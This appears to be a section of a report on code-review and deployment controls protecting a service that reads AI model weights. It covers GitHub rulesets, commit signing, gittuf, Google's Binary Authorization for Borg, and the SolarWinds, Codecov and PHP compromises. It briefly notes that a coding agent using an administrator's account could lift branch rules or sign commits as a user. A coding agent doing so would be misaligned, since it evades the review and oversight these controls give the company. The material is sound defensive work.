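Code-owner rules can also stop working without an attack. GitHub skips any line of a CODEOWNERS file that has invalid syntax, and ignores the whole file if it is 3 MB or larger. If a listed team loses its write permission, GitHub assigns no owner, and an approval from anyone with write permission may then suffice. According to GitLab's *Code Owners*, if a company lists a subgroup as an owner but doesn't invite it to the project, the subgroup's approval becomes optional. In both cases the file still lists the right team, so an auditor should test the rule with a real pull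 request.

When one line of a CODEOWNERS file lists two owners, GitHub accepts approval from either. A company that wants approval from both the service's engineers and the security team can use the "required reviewers" rule in a ruleset, which covers up to 15 teams and sets a number of approvals for each. The list of files is part of the ruleset, so only people who can edit the rules can change it.

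### Dismissing an objection

Suppose Ben requests changes because the new address looks wrong. GitHub blocks the merge, but by default anyone with write permission can dismiss his review, so that the change isn't stuck if he is away. This default is safe only if the person who dismisses the review is not the one who wants the change merged. Ana could dismiss Ben's review and ask a less careful colleague to approve.

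On March 6, 2017, GitHub announced in *Restrict review dismissals with protected branches* that administrators could restrict who could dismiss reviews under its older branch protection rules. Rulesets lacked this restriction until July 7, 2026, when GitHub announced in *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* that administrators could name the users, teams and apps allowed to dismiss a review. Before then, a company that used rulesets could have kept an old branch protection rule for this purpose, since GitHub enforces both.

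Two-party review still holds when an objection is dismissed, because another person must approve the change. But dismissal removes the opinion of the one reviewer who found a problem, and for access to weights that opinion probably matters most.

### Administrators, bypass lists and rules switched off

GitHub's older branch protection rules do not apply to repository administrators unless someone selects "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Rulesets instead have a bypass list, which can include roles, teams and apps. Since May 2026 it can also include individual users (GitHub, *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming*, 2026). Administrators can now exempt one service account without creating a team for it, which perhaps also makes exemptions easier to grant.

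Companies often add exemptions to keep automation running. *Transitioning To Rulesets In The Gutenberg Repository* (2026) describes a WordPress release process in which the app that pushes new version numbers to the main branch could not do so. Exempting the app can solve such a problem, but anyone who controls the app can then push other changes too. It is safer to have the app open a pull request for a person to approve, although releases then have to wait for that person.

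Three kinds of exemption are available in rulesets:

- An account with "always allow" can push directly to the branch.
- An account with "for pull requests only" must open a pull request, which leaves a clearer record, but can then merge it without approval.
- An "exempt" account skips the rules silently. GitHub introduced this option in September 2025, in *New ruleset bypass type* (2025), for trusted automation and large migrations.

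The company's count of 17 would be the same under all three, because each lets one identity merge unapproved code. The "exempt" type is the worst choice for sensitive code because it also leaves no prominent audit record. On August 25, 2026, GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) announced charts of bypasses over time and of the accounts that bypass most often. The charts probably understate the problem where "exempt" accounts are common. An account that has never used its exemption is still a risk if someone steals it.

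Even when the bypass list is empty, some people can still edit it. An administrator, or a coding agent using an administrator's account, can also lift the rules briefly, as in SLSA's example. GitHub offers this as a convenience, and *Managing rulesets for a repository* mentions temporarily disabling a ruleset as a reason to edit it. GitHub neither enforces nor evaluates a disabled ruleset, so a merge during that time should not appear among the bypasses. A ruleset in "evaluate" mode records violations but does not block them, although it may look like protection in a list of rules.

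The company should define the ruleset for the whole organization, because repository administrators can't edit an organization-wide ruleset from the repository's settings. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* says that only organization owners and people with a specific permission can manage one. If 3 of the company's 12 repository administrators are also organization owners, an organization-wide ruleset with an empty bypass list would reduce the 17 identities to 3. To reduce them to zero, the company would have to require review for changes to the rules as well, and GitHub's ruleset settings have no option for that. Until it can, the company should at least alert someone who isn't an owner to every rule change.

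### What experts think these controls are worth

Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, asked 17 experts to rate 33 safeguards for usefulness and cost, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Review of merge requests had the highest average usefulness, 4.6, and a cost of 3.8. Protecting the production branch scored 4.2 for usefulness and 2.0 for cost, which gave it the best ratio of usefulness to cost of all the safeguards, 2.10.

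With 17 people, small differences in the averages mean little. The next most useful safeguards scored 4.3, so review would have lost its lead if about five experts had rated it one point lower. Branch protection barely beat removing unused dependencies, at 2.05, and two experts could have reversed that order. The ratio also treats a cost of 4 as twice a cost of 2, which a rating scale can't establish. The difference in cost between branch protection and review is much harder to dismiss, because most of the group would have had to change their ratings by about two points to remove it.

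These ratings are also opinions about usefulness, not measurements of attacks stopped. Ladisa and colleagues excluded attacks by insiders, so the ratings are weak evidence about an employee who wants to copy weights. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) again puts branch protection first, but it reuses the same 17 experts' ratings, so it is not independent evidence.

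The two safeguards are also hard to compare, because a branch rule that requires approval does little without someone to do the reviewing. The setting takes minutes to turn on, while reviewers spend time on every change. The survey does support the view that a company already reviewing its changes should also enforce review, since enforcement adds little work.

### What each setting leaves open

| Setting | What it blocks | What remains |
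|---|---|---|
| Require a pull request with one approval | Direct pushes, and merges that only the author's account has approved | Code added after the approval, and exempt accounts |
| Dismiss stale approvals | Replacing approved code before the merge | A reviewer who pushes a commit and then approves it |
| Require approval of the latest push | Approval by whoever pushed last | Earlier commits by the approver, and one person with two accounts |
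| Require two approvals, with stale ones dismissed | A reviewer's own commits going in with no other reader | Careless reviewers, and people who act together |
| Accept required checks only from a named app | Authors who mark their own tests as passed | Skipped checks, and tests that miss the problem |
| Protect release branches and tags | Moving a release name to unreviewed code | Pipelines that build from names the pattern misses |
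| Require code owners, including for the CODEOWNERS file | Approval by someone unfamiliar with the code, and quiet changes of owner | Invalid lines, and owners without write permission |
| Restrict who can dismiss reviews | An author clearing a colleague's objection | The people allowed to dismiss reviews |
| Empty the bypass list and include administrators | Merges by exempt people and tokens | Administrators who can edit the rule |
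| Set the ruleset for the whole organization | Repository administrators switching it off | Organization owners, and anyone else with permission to manage rulesets |

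## What signed commits and signed artifacts prove, from 2012

A code host keeps its approvals and branch rules in its own database, so anyone checking whether Ben approved Ana's change to the weight-loading service has to trust the host's software and administrators. A digital signature is evidence that people can check without the host. Git could already sign tags, and Git 1.7.9, released in January 2012, added signatures on individual commits. People often assume these signatures prove more than they do.

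### What a signature establishes

Ana keeps a private key secret and gives out the matching public key. Her computer combines the private key with the bytes of a file to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If somebody changes a single byte, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone who could use Ana's private key signed these exact bytes, but not that this person was Ana or that the code is safe.

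The checker also has to find out which public key belongs to Ana. GitHub began displaying badges on signed commits in April 2016 (*GPG signature verification*, 2016). For most signatures, GitHub looks for the key among those users have added to their accounts. An intruder who takes over Ana's account can presumably add another key.

Anyone can put any name and email address on a Git commit, and GitHub links the commit to whichever account has registered that address, as Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*. A forged commit can therefore appear next to the victim's profile. In 2021 an attacker put two maintainers' names on malicious commits to the PHP project.

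A commit signature covers the files, the message, the names and the hash of the previous commit. If Ana signs a commit, nobody can change any of these without invalidating her signature. But signing her own commits doesn't stop someone else from making an unsigned one in her name. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, GitHub marks such a commit "Unverified" only if Ana has turned on "vigilant mode", which is off by default. Otherwise it shows no label.

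### Who wrote, committed, pushed, reviewed and built

The person who commits a change may not have written it. Linux kernel developers send changes by email, and a maintainer turns them into commits. The maintainer's signature identifies the maintainer, and everyone else has to trust the maintainer about who wrote the code. The Git developer Jeff King, replying to Beller (2017) in the mailing-list thread *Differentiate signed (commits/tags/pushes)*, thought the most useful meaning of a commit signature was to identify the committer.

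A signature on a commit does not cover the push that puts it on a branch. Suppose Ana signs a commit that contains a dangerous experiment and pushes it to a branch called "do-not-use". Someone else with write access could put the same commit on main, and her signature would still be valid. *Signed git pushes*, a post on a site for Linux kernel developers, gives this as a reason to sign the push as well. A signed push includes a certificate that names the branch and its old and new revisions. Junio Hamano, Git's maintainer, explained the need for signed pushes in Git's *push*, the message that introduced the feature. His signature on the tag v2.0.1 meant that he wanted to call that revision version 2.0.1, not that he wanted it on his main branch. Most public code hosts have not enabled signed pushes.

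The table shows which of the five claims a valid signature from a trusted key supports.

| Signed object | Who wrote the change | Who committed it | Who pushed it | Who reviewed it | Who built the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tag | No | No | No | No | No |
| Signed commit | Only on the committer's word | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signed push | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Host-signed squash merge | Only on the host's word | Yes, the host | No | No | No |
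| Review attestation | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Build provenance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Package signature | No | No | No | No | Only who released it |

A signed tag supports none of the five, although it shows who gave a revision its release name. A package signature shows that the publisher released this exact file, but it would be valid even if the publisher built the file from code that nobody reviewed.

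### Why a signed commit is no evidence of review

Ana signs her commit before Ben sees it, so the signature is the same whether or not he approves the change. If the company with 200 engineers required signed commits on main, the 17 people and tokens that can merge without approval could still do so, as long as they signed their own changes. The requirement might stop a thief who had stolen a password but not a signing key, though this is doubtful on GitHub, which automatically signs commits that a logged-in user makes through its website.

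Merging can also discard the author's signature. In a squash merge, the host combines the commits in a pull request into a new one and signs it with its own key. Mergify, a company that sells merging software, noticed that this let unsigned work onto branches that required signed commits, and reported it to GitHub as a security bug. According to Mergify's *(Un)signed commits*, GitHub replied that it did not consider its own signature worth less than a user's. Requiring signed commits on main therefore guarantees that the commits there are signed, but not that the engineers who wrote the code signed anything.

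GitHub's "rebase and merge" option produces unsigned commits. It recreates each of Ana's commits on top of the latest main. Her original signature covers the hash of the previous commit, so it isn't valid for the new version. GitHub doesn't have her private key, and it doesn't sign these commits with its own. For the new commits to carry her signature, Ana has to rebase on her own computer and sign the result.

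The host's signature is only as trustworthy as the host. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, note that an attacker who controls the server can alter a change made through the website, and the host will still mark it as verified. Statements about reviews have the same weakness if the host signs them, as SLSA expects. In *Towards adding verifiability to web-based Git repositories*, Afzali, Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed letting users sign for themselves.

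### Signed records of the whole process

Even when every commit has a valid signature, Git doesn't sign the pointer that determines which commit a branch name such as "main" refers to. *On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions* (Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can exploit this gap to give developers inconsistent views of a repository. A developer might then leave out a security fix or merge untested code into production. The paper proposed a signed log of developers' actions, which gives everyone a shared history to check against.

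King doubted that the attack mattered much in practice. In *Re: USENIX paper on Git* (King, 2016), he pointed out that people already download and run software without checking signatures. He thought a chain of push certificates could do the same job as the log. He also noted that neither method stops a server from withholding the newest entries and showing a user an old but validly signed state.

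In 2019 Torres-Arias and others published in-toto, a framework that covers the steps between writing software and publishing it. The project's owner lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files. The survey *SoK* (Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes how a verifier can then confirm that nobody tampered with the files between steps. If someone replaced the weight-loading service's container image after the build, the new image's hash would not match the builder's record.

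Sigstore makes signing easier by removing the need to look after a key for years. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Its companion, Gitsign, does the same for commits. This suits people who would otherwise lose their keys, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

Neither tool is enough to establish review. An in-toto record can name the commit a builder used, but as *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether the maintainers had legitimately put that commit on main, a gap gittuf tries to close.

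### Two approvals in gittuf

Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025) present gittuf in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*. Gittuf stores the approval policy, the reviewers' signatures and a signed log of every push inside the repository. Anyone with a copy can then check whether people followed the policy, without relying on the host.

Suppose the company uses gittuf for the weight-loading service. Three repository owners hold the keys to the policy, and two of them must sign any change to it. The policy requires two signatures from Ana, Ben and their colleague Cleo for each change to main. Ana's new line then goes through these steps:

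1. Ana pushes her change to a working branch, and Ben reads it.
2. Ben signs an approval attestation. It names main, the revision that main points to now, and the hash of the complete set of files that main should contain afterwards.
3. Ana moves main to the new revision and signs a log entry recording the move.
4. The build machine fetches the log and looks up the policy that was in force at that point. It finds Ben's signature on the approval and Ana's on the log entry, and checks that the starting revision and the resulting files match what Ben approved.

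If Ana adds a line after Ben approves, the files no longer match his attestation and the check fails. Under GitHub's default settings, she could still merge the added line. No one can reuse Ben's approval later to return main to this version, because main would no longer be at the starting revision he named. An administrator can't switch off the rule alone, even briefly, because two owners must sign the policy.

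Ben approves the hash of the files rather than the hash of the commit, because a commit's hash depends on details such as its creation time, which he can't know in advance. His approval is also unaffected if the commit's hash changes but the files don't. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) showed that someone without the signing key can turn one signed commit into several, with the same contents and valid signatures but different hashes. GitHub marked all of them "Verified". This doesn't let unreviewed code in, but a list that blocks a malicious commit by its hash will miss the copies.

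The gittuf client doesn't necessarily stop a bad push from reaching the host. It detects the violation when somebody verifies the log, and any honest user with write access can then restore the last valid state. For code that can read weights, the company should therefore have the build machine verify the log and refuse to build if the check fails. The policy also counts signing identities, so the owners must make sure that no one person controls two of the listed identities.

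### What gittuf costs

Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the overhead on copies of two large repositories, Git and Kubernetes, a system for running containers. The extra records increased storage by 0.70% to 3.62%. Verification took up to 0.59 seconds per push when the policy covered individual folders as well as the main branch, and less than 0.1 seconds when it covered only the branch. Checking 1,000 Kubernetes pushes at once took about 22 seconds with the branch rule alone and almost seven minutes with the folder rules.

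This overhead seems small for a service that guards model weights. But the researchers created the log entries themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how much work gittuf makes for engineers. The full protection applies only if everyone who pushes installs gittuf. A GitHub app can turn an ordinary approval into a gittuf attestation, but when someone clicks "merge", the host makes the change and has no key that the policy trusts. A team could trust a key held by the host, but then it would again depend partly on the host.

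Yelgundhalli and colleagues, who designed gittuf, also examined seven past attacks on source repositories and concluded that it would have protected against all of them. Their analysis did not include a test against live attackers. Bloomberg was piloting the tool when they wrote. The OpenSSF has since promoted it from "sandbox" to "incubating", the next stage for its projects, as it announced in *From Sandbox to Incubating*.

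Gittuf doesn't solve King's problem of a server that withholds new entries. Its designers exclude this problem, reasoning that developers talk to each other and would soon notice. A deployment machine can't rely on such conversations, so it needs another way to detect that its copy is out of date.

### Stolen keys and signatures nobody checks

A thief who copies Ana's private key can make signatures indistinguishable from hers. She can revoke the key, but GitHub keeps the "Verified" badge on every commit it has already checked. This is reasonable, because otherwise years of honest work would lose their badges whenever someone left the company, but it means investigators can't use the badge to separate Ana's last commits from the thief's first ones. Gittuf also accepts signatures from before the revocation, and its log records which those are. The rule requiring two signatures protects better,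 because one stolen key can't satisfy it. A lost key is less serious, because the policy's owners can replace it.

Automation makes the meaning of a signature less certain. GitHub lets apps make verified commits under their own identities, so a "Verified" badge doesn't show that a person was involved. A program that can use Ana's key, such as a coding agent on her computer, produces the same signature that she would. A key that requires a physical touch for every signature would make it harder for a program to sign as Ana, though she could still touch it out of habit. The company should at least keep bots' keys off the list of keys that can approve changes.

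Few open-source developers sign their commits. Holtgrave and colleagues studied about 50,000 important open-source projects and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit, and that in 72.1% of the projects nobody had. Sharma and Kancherla looked at 60 popular repositories over five years, leaving out commits made by bots or through GitHub's website. About 10% of the remaining commits had verified signatures. The share was 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine learning projects, but these differences are rough because each group had 15 repositories. Public projects are also weak evidence of what AI developers do internally, partly because a company can require its employees to sign, which volunteer projects may find harder.

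More signing would achieve little unless somebody checked the signatures. King complained in 2016 that Git had almost no tools for deciding whether a signature made sense or whom to trust. But whenever GNU Guix, a system for installing software, fetches its own code, it checks that authorized developers signed every new commit, and it can do so offline, according to *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022).

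Tom Jones, an administrator who joined Beller's thread, described servers that apply a similar check to their own settings. Each server installs a revision only if it is newer than the current one and signed with an administrator's key. The servers enforce this rule, but they require only one signature, so any administrator can still deploy a change alone.

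## Google's check at deployment, published in 2019

Jones's servers check only who signed a change, while Google's production systems also check what the change is and where it came from. In December 2019, Google released a white paper on Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which blocks a program from starting unless its code and settings came through the company's review process. Borg, the software that assigns programs to Google's machines, launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025) in *How Google Does It*.

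The check is much older than the white paper. Google had used BAB for more than eight years by 2021, according to *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021), its announcement of the open specification that BAB inspired. In an earlier product announcement, *Deploy only what you trust*, Guo said "almost a decade", perhaps counting a predecessor.

### Four steps before a program runs

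By default, Google requires code review, a verifiable build, deployment in a container and a service identity.

Most of Google's source code is in one central repository. At least one engineer other than the author must approve each change, and a system's owners must approve changes to it. The single repository lets Google enforce review in one place, whereas a company with hundreds of repositories has to keep the branch rules correct in all of them.

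The build system runs in an environment isolated from the employees who start the builds. It signs provenance for each build, which includes hashes of the output. Because a build can run arbitrary commands, Google designed the system to stop one build from influencing another or tampering with the provenance.

The build system then packages the program into a container image. Engineers replace containers instead of editing them in place, so changing running software normally requires a new deployment, which Borg can check.

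Finally, the program runs under a service identity. Other services grant this identity access, and several programs may share it. Only the employees responsible for running a service can start or modify programs under its identity.

### One deployment

Suppose the weight-loading service ran on Borg, and Ben has approved Ana's change to the line that sets where backup copies go. The deployment would then go as follows:

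1. Ana merges the change, and the build system produces an image with signed provenance.
2. Cleo, the on-call engineer, submits a job, which is a request to run the program. The job's configuration names the image and the start-up options, and the job will run under the weight-loading service's identity.
3. Borg Prime, Borg's central controller, sends the job to BAB for checking. It does this even though Cleo has permission to deploy the service.
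4. BAB compares the image and the options with the policy for that identity.
5. If the job complies, Borg Prime issues it a cryptographic certificate for the identity and starts it. Otherwise the job gets no certificate and doesn't start.
6. The running program presents the certificate to the storage service, which lets it read the weights.

According to Spradlin and colleagues, a check like the one in step 4 has to verify that the provenance carries a valid signature from the expected key, that the hash in it matches the artifact, and that its contents satisfy every rule in the policy. Without the hash comparison, someone could attach genuine provenance to a different program.

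If Cleo ran an unapproved program on some other machine, it would lack the certificate from step 5, so the storage service would deny it access to the data. Google describes this as a move from "job identity" to "code identity". Under job identity, giving a service access to the weights means trusting everyone who can run programs as that service, whereas under code identity it means trusting specific reviewed code that nobody can modify without approval.

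### What the default policy requires

Every service on Borg must have a policy. By default, it has three requirements:

- **Auditable code.** Investigators can trace the image back to source code that people can read. Google keeps this source for at least 18 months, even if nobody ever submitted it to the repository.
- **Submitted code.** The build used code from a specified location in the repository.
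- **Submitted configuration.** Any options supplied at deployment went through the same review and submission as code.

If code only had to be auditable, an engineer could run unreviewed code, although an investigator could read it afterwards. The rule that code must be submitted requires review only indirectly. Google says that submission "generally implies" a code review, so BAB appears to check where the code came from and rely on the repository to enforce approval. If the company with 200 engineers added such a check, its 17 exempt people and tokens could still merge unreviewed code into main, and that code would pass the check. A deploy-time check therefore also needs a strict branch rule.

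Start-up options count as code because, like the backup destination, they can change what a program does. Spradlin and colleagues give the more ordinary example of an engineer who turns on test-only debugging features in production. Under the default policy, Borg rejects a job whose options nobody has reviewed. A check on the deployment request can't cover settings that the program fetches later, for example from a database, so those need a separate control.

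Changes to the policy need review too, so that an engineer can't loosen it, deploy an unreviewed program, and then restore the policy. Spradlin and colleagues also recommend applying exactly one policy to each deployment, because if there are two, it may be unclear whether a program must satisfy both. A company can still set global rules by testing that every service's policy meets them.

### What a branch rule misses

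Suppose an on-call engineer builds the weight-loading program on a workstation from a copy of the source with one extra, unreviewed line. The branch rule has no effect, because the engineer never merges anything. Restricting who can deploy doesn't help either, because on-call engineers need permission to deploy. With only those two controls, the program would start under the service's identity and could read the weights.

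BAB blocks this program because the workstation can't produce provenance signed by the official build system. The table compares what one on-call engineer could do under each arrangement, assuming the engineer is not on the bypass list.

| Action | Branch rule only | Branch rule and Google's default policy |
|---|---|---|
| Merge into main without approval | The code host refuses | The code host refuses |
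| Deploy a program built on a workstation | The program runs | Borg refuses, because the provenance is missing |
| Deploy an official build of an unreviewed branch | The program runs | Borg refuses, because the source location is wrong |
| Start a reviewed program with unreviewed options | The program runs | Borg refuses, because nobody submitted the options |
| Loosen the deployment policy | No policy exists | Another engineer must approve the change |
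| Use the emergency override | No override is necessary | The program runs, and Google's security team gets a notification |

### Checks on running jobs, and emergencies

At least once a day, BAB checks running jobs for any that started through the emergency override, or that complied when they started but break a stricter policy written later. For this check, Google's engineers had to combine three logs to work out what each job was running, because a Borg job request refers to software packages and reserved machine resources whose details are in other logs.

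The emergency override also serves as a backup when BAB itself fails and would otherwise block every deployment. Besides the engineer's justification, the log entry includes a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, which helps investigators.

Google is stricter with what it calls foundational services, such as those that manage identities and access. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, even emergency access to these services requires a colleague's approval. Google makes one exception, for recovering from a lockout. It keeps the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything done during the recovery session. An AI developer should probably treat a service that reads model weights the same way.

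### Exceptions to the policy

A service without access to sensitive data can have a policy that requires only auditable code or turns BAB off. Other services can get an approved exception in what Google describes as rare cases. A service can also opt out of blocking at deployment if its owners justify the choice, and BAB then only monitors its jobs. Google uses alternative controls for some machine-learning code that engineers revise repeatedly.

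These exceptions may explain why Google's statements about coverage seem to conflict. In 2021 Google called BAB mandatory for all production workloads. In June 2024 Google Cloud said that "the majority" of production workloads ran verifiably built, peer-reviewed code, and that some workloads must always run without BAB. Both can be true if every service needs a policy but some policies require very little. A company that adopts a similar system should therefore track how many of its services use the strict default, not just how many have a policy.

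Exceptions also create a risk for other programs on the same machine. Containers share the machine's operating system, so a malicious program could exploit an operating system flaw to take control of the machine and reach the other programs. Google runs its least protected workloads on separate development machines. It can also confine a program in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but this may reduce efficiency by 10% or more.

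### Administrators who don't need to deploy anything

On Borg, the members of a production role administer a service identity. They can read and delete the role's data and run code with its authority. If Google checked only deployments, any of them could still do these things alone, so it applies a second set of controls to them, called No Persons, or NoPe.

Under NoPe, engineers work through a "safe proxy", a tool that runs only a fixed set of commands and requires a colleague's approval for the risky ones. An engineer who needs more access can request temporary membership of the role, which also requires approval and typically lasts less than a day. Google has also restricted shell access, which lets a person type commands directly on a machine. Someone with a shell could change a running program or copy its credentials, so most employees no longer have one on production machines. A few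 low-level infrastructure teams still do, but they need another person's authorization.

Google Cloud says many but not all services use the strictest levels of both NoPe and BAB. An AI developer that copied only BAB could review every line of the weight-loading service and still let an on-call engineer copy the weights from a command line.

### Third-party code

Google's review is weaker for code written elsewhere. When its engineers import a change to an open-source library, they verify that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version. But Google acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls over every change the library's developers make. A program can therefore meet the default policy while containing outside code that only its author has read.

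### What it took to introduce

Google's infrastructure was already unusually uniform. Most teams used the same systems for source control, review, building and deployment, and code review was part of the culture. Google says this made BAB easier to adopt and strengthened its guarantees. The company has since extended BAB to other build and deployment systems. A business whose teams all use different tools would find such a check much harder to adopt.

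Google's build system originally stored provenance in a database, and the deploy-time check looked it up by the artifact's hash. Many builds produce identical files, so one hash could have many provenance records, and the hash of an empty file had millions. The check had to search these records for one that satisfied the policy, which took several orders of magnitude longer than the target of 100 milliseconds. When the search failed, the engineer learned only that no record met the policy. In one case, there were 497,129 records. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend attaching the provenance to the artifact.

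To win over product teams, Google first asked a few service owners to volunteer, and later made named people in each team responsible for adoption. It also began by recording violations without blocking them. Lees and Chuvakin report that operations staff then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually monitor only briefly, to check that the rules are correct, before enforcing them.

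BAB also reduced the work of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Google's staff used to check manually that financial reporting systems followed the required controls. BAB automated many of these checks, which let the compliance team cover more services. In principle, an auditor could then test the policy instead of sampling 25 releases, but would still need complete lists of overrides and exceptions.

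Google's most detailed public account of BAB dates from May 2024 and says the systems may have changed since. Neither that account nor the one by Lees and Chuvakin reports how many unauthorized deployments BAB has blocked, how often engineers override it or how many services have exceptions. Google's long use of BAB is good evidence that a very large company can work under such a check. The argument that BAB stops insiders depends mostly on its design. That argument is persuasive for the workstation example, but the design can't show how well Google manages its exceptions.

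### What other companies can use

Many companies run containers on Kubernetes, which does a similar job to Borg. By default, Kubernetes runs an image without verifying who built it, as Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* explains. Companies can add an admission controller, a component that accepts or refuses each request to start a container.

Google Cloud sells a deployment check called Binary Authorization, which became generally available in September 2019, according to the *Binary Authorization release notes*. A customer's build system signs the hash of an image, and the product checks the signature before the image can run. Rules can differ between Kubernetes service accounts, the closest equivalent to Borg's service identities.

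The product's rules govern only images, whereas BAB's default policy also covers start-up options. A customer therefore needs another control on options, such as a deployment process that accepts only reviewed configuration files. The product's emergency override is easier to use than BAB's. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that an engineer turns it on with a label in the deployment request. The product logs each use automatically, but the customer has to set up any alert.

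As with a signed package, a signature on an image doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code. A build system that signs everything it builds will sign an image of Ana's working branch before Ben has seen it. Block, a financial technology company, says its admission controller must also check attestations about the build to establish that an image came from a branch requiring two approvals. Block's signed data can include the repository, the commit and the branch. A rule that accepts only images from main would then be about as strong as the protection on main.

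Block's controller has ten seconds to verify all the images in a request, and Kubernetes is set to refuse the request if the check can't finish. In the namespaces that hold Kubernetes' own system components, Block appears to let requests through when the controller is down. Refusing by default is safer for a service that reads weights, but the check must then be reliable enough not to cause outages.

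Another approach is to sign an image only after confirming the review. In December 2018, the e-commerce company Shopify released Voucher, a tool that runs several checks on an image and can use a different key for each one. Shopify says that Voucher can create a signature based on approvals recorded in GitHub, and a production cluster can then refuse any image without it. However, according to Voucher's documentation, its "approved" check tests whether the source passed all the checks required in the code repository. If a repository requires tests but no approval, unreviewed code might pass. A company should try to deploy an unapproved change before relying on the signature.

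In June 2025 GitHub released a preview of a similar control. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) describes how a cluster can block images that lack particular attestations, including ones a company defines itself. One of these could state that someone other than the author approved the exact revision in the image. The program that signs it would have to confirm the approval with the code host, and no one person should be able to change that program or use its key.

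## Compromises of 2020 and 2021 that avoided source review

When Google published its white paper in December 2019, intruders had already been inside SolarWinds for three months. SolarWinds later dated the first break-in to September 4, 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). Many large companies and US government agencies managed their networks with the company's Orion software. The intruders put a backdoor into Orion without changing its source repository. In early 2021, attackers also got around code review at Codecov and at the PHP project. An experiment on the Linux kernel tested what happens when someone submits flawed code for review.

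### SolarWinds: clean source, altered build

The intruders installed malware on the server that compiled Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms SolarWinds hired, describes how it worked:

1. Every second, the malware checked whether the server was building Orion.
2. If so, it replaced one source file with a copy that contained the backdoor.
3. The compiler read the altered file and produced a working version of Orion.
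4. When the build ended, the malware put the original file back.

The malware first checked that the file was the version the attackers expected, because a failed build would have led SolarWinds' developers to investigate. Reviewers had nothing to find because the repository was clean, and so was the copy on the server before and after each build.

Two customers had sent support inquiries that, in hindsight, seem related to the attack, SC Media reported. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor only in December 2020, while investigating an intrusion into its own network. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the infected software by then, but only a few hundred received further malware, according to SecurityWeek.

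Branch rules and signed commits could not have stopped this attack, because they protect only the repository. Signing the finished program wouldn't have helped either, since the company would have signed whatever the server produced. Even a deploy-time check like Google's works only if the builder is uncompromised. If the infected server had also signed the provenance, it could have listed the correct repository and revision for a program that contained other code.

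One remedy is to create a fresh machine for each build and discard it afterwards. The malware on SolarWinds' build server restarted whenever the server did, but discarding the machine would have removed it, unless the attackers had also infected the template for new machines.

A stronger remedy is to build the same revision on a second system, run by different administrators, and compare the hashes of the results. An attacker would then have to alter both systems in the same way. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Many builds aren't, often because the compiler records the time or a folder name in its output. For a service that can read model weights, making the build reproducible is probably worth the effort.

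### Codecov: a script changed after release

Codecov measures how much of a customer's code the customer's tests run. Customers ran the company's Bash Uploader, a script that sends test results to Codecov, in their own CI/CD pipelines. Many pipelines downloaded the latest copy of the script and ran it immediately.

According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)*, the attacker found a storage key that remained in an intermediate layer of a container image the company had published. The attacker used the key to replace the script that customers downloaded from Codecov's cloud storage. The new version sent the attacker the pipeline's environment variables, where companies often keep passwords and access tokens.

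The attacker first altered the script on January 31, 2021, and Codecov discovered this on April 1, according to *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. During those 60 days, a reviewer reading the script's source on GitHub would have seen nothing wrong. A customer found the change by comparing the downloaded script's hash with the one on GitHub, which the attacker could not alter because the stolen key gave no access to GitHub. If Codecov had published the hash only in the same cloud storage as the script, the attacker could have replaced both.

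Codecov acknowledged that it had not properly documented how to make this comparison. It has not said how many customers lost credentials, but the change affected everyone who ran the altered script, including those who ran it through Codecov's add-ons for three build services. The attackers reached some source code at one victim, the security company Rapid7, according to Security Magazine's *Rapid7 victim of a software supply chain breach*.

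A pipeline that refused to run any script whose hash differed from an approved one would have stopped the attack. The approved hash should be in the customer's own repository, so that accepting a new version requires a reviewed change. Codecov replaced the script with a signed program and set up alerts for changes to the stored file.

The attack also shows that the count of identities can be incomplete. If the company with 200 engineers had run the uploader in its build, anyone holding Codecov's storage key could have run code there without any action by the 34 people and tokens the company counted.

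### PHP: two commits that nobody had to approve

PHP is a programming language that many websites run on. On March 28, 2021, an attacker pushed two malicious commits to its main repository under maintainers' names. The first, under the name of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, would have let an outsider run commands on any web server using that version of PHP. The maintainer Nikita Popov removed it within hours. The attacker then restored it under Popov's name, and another maintainer removed it again.

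A reviewer would almost certainly have caught the backdoor pushed to PHP's Git server. The attacker called the change a typo fix but added eleven lines of code and made little attempt to hide their purpose, as PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) pointed out. But the server accepted direct pushes, so maintainers saw the commits only after they had taken effect. No release contained the backdoor, and the affected branch was not due for release until the end of the year. The project still delayed two updates by two weeks to check the rest of the code.

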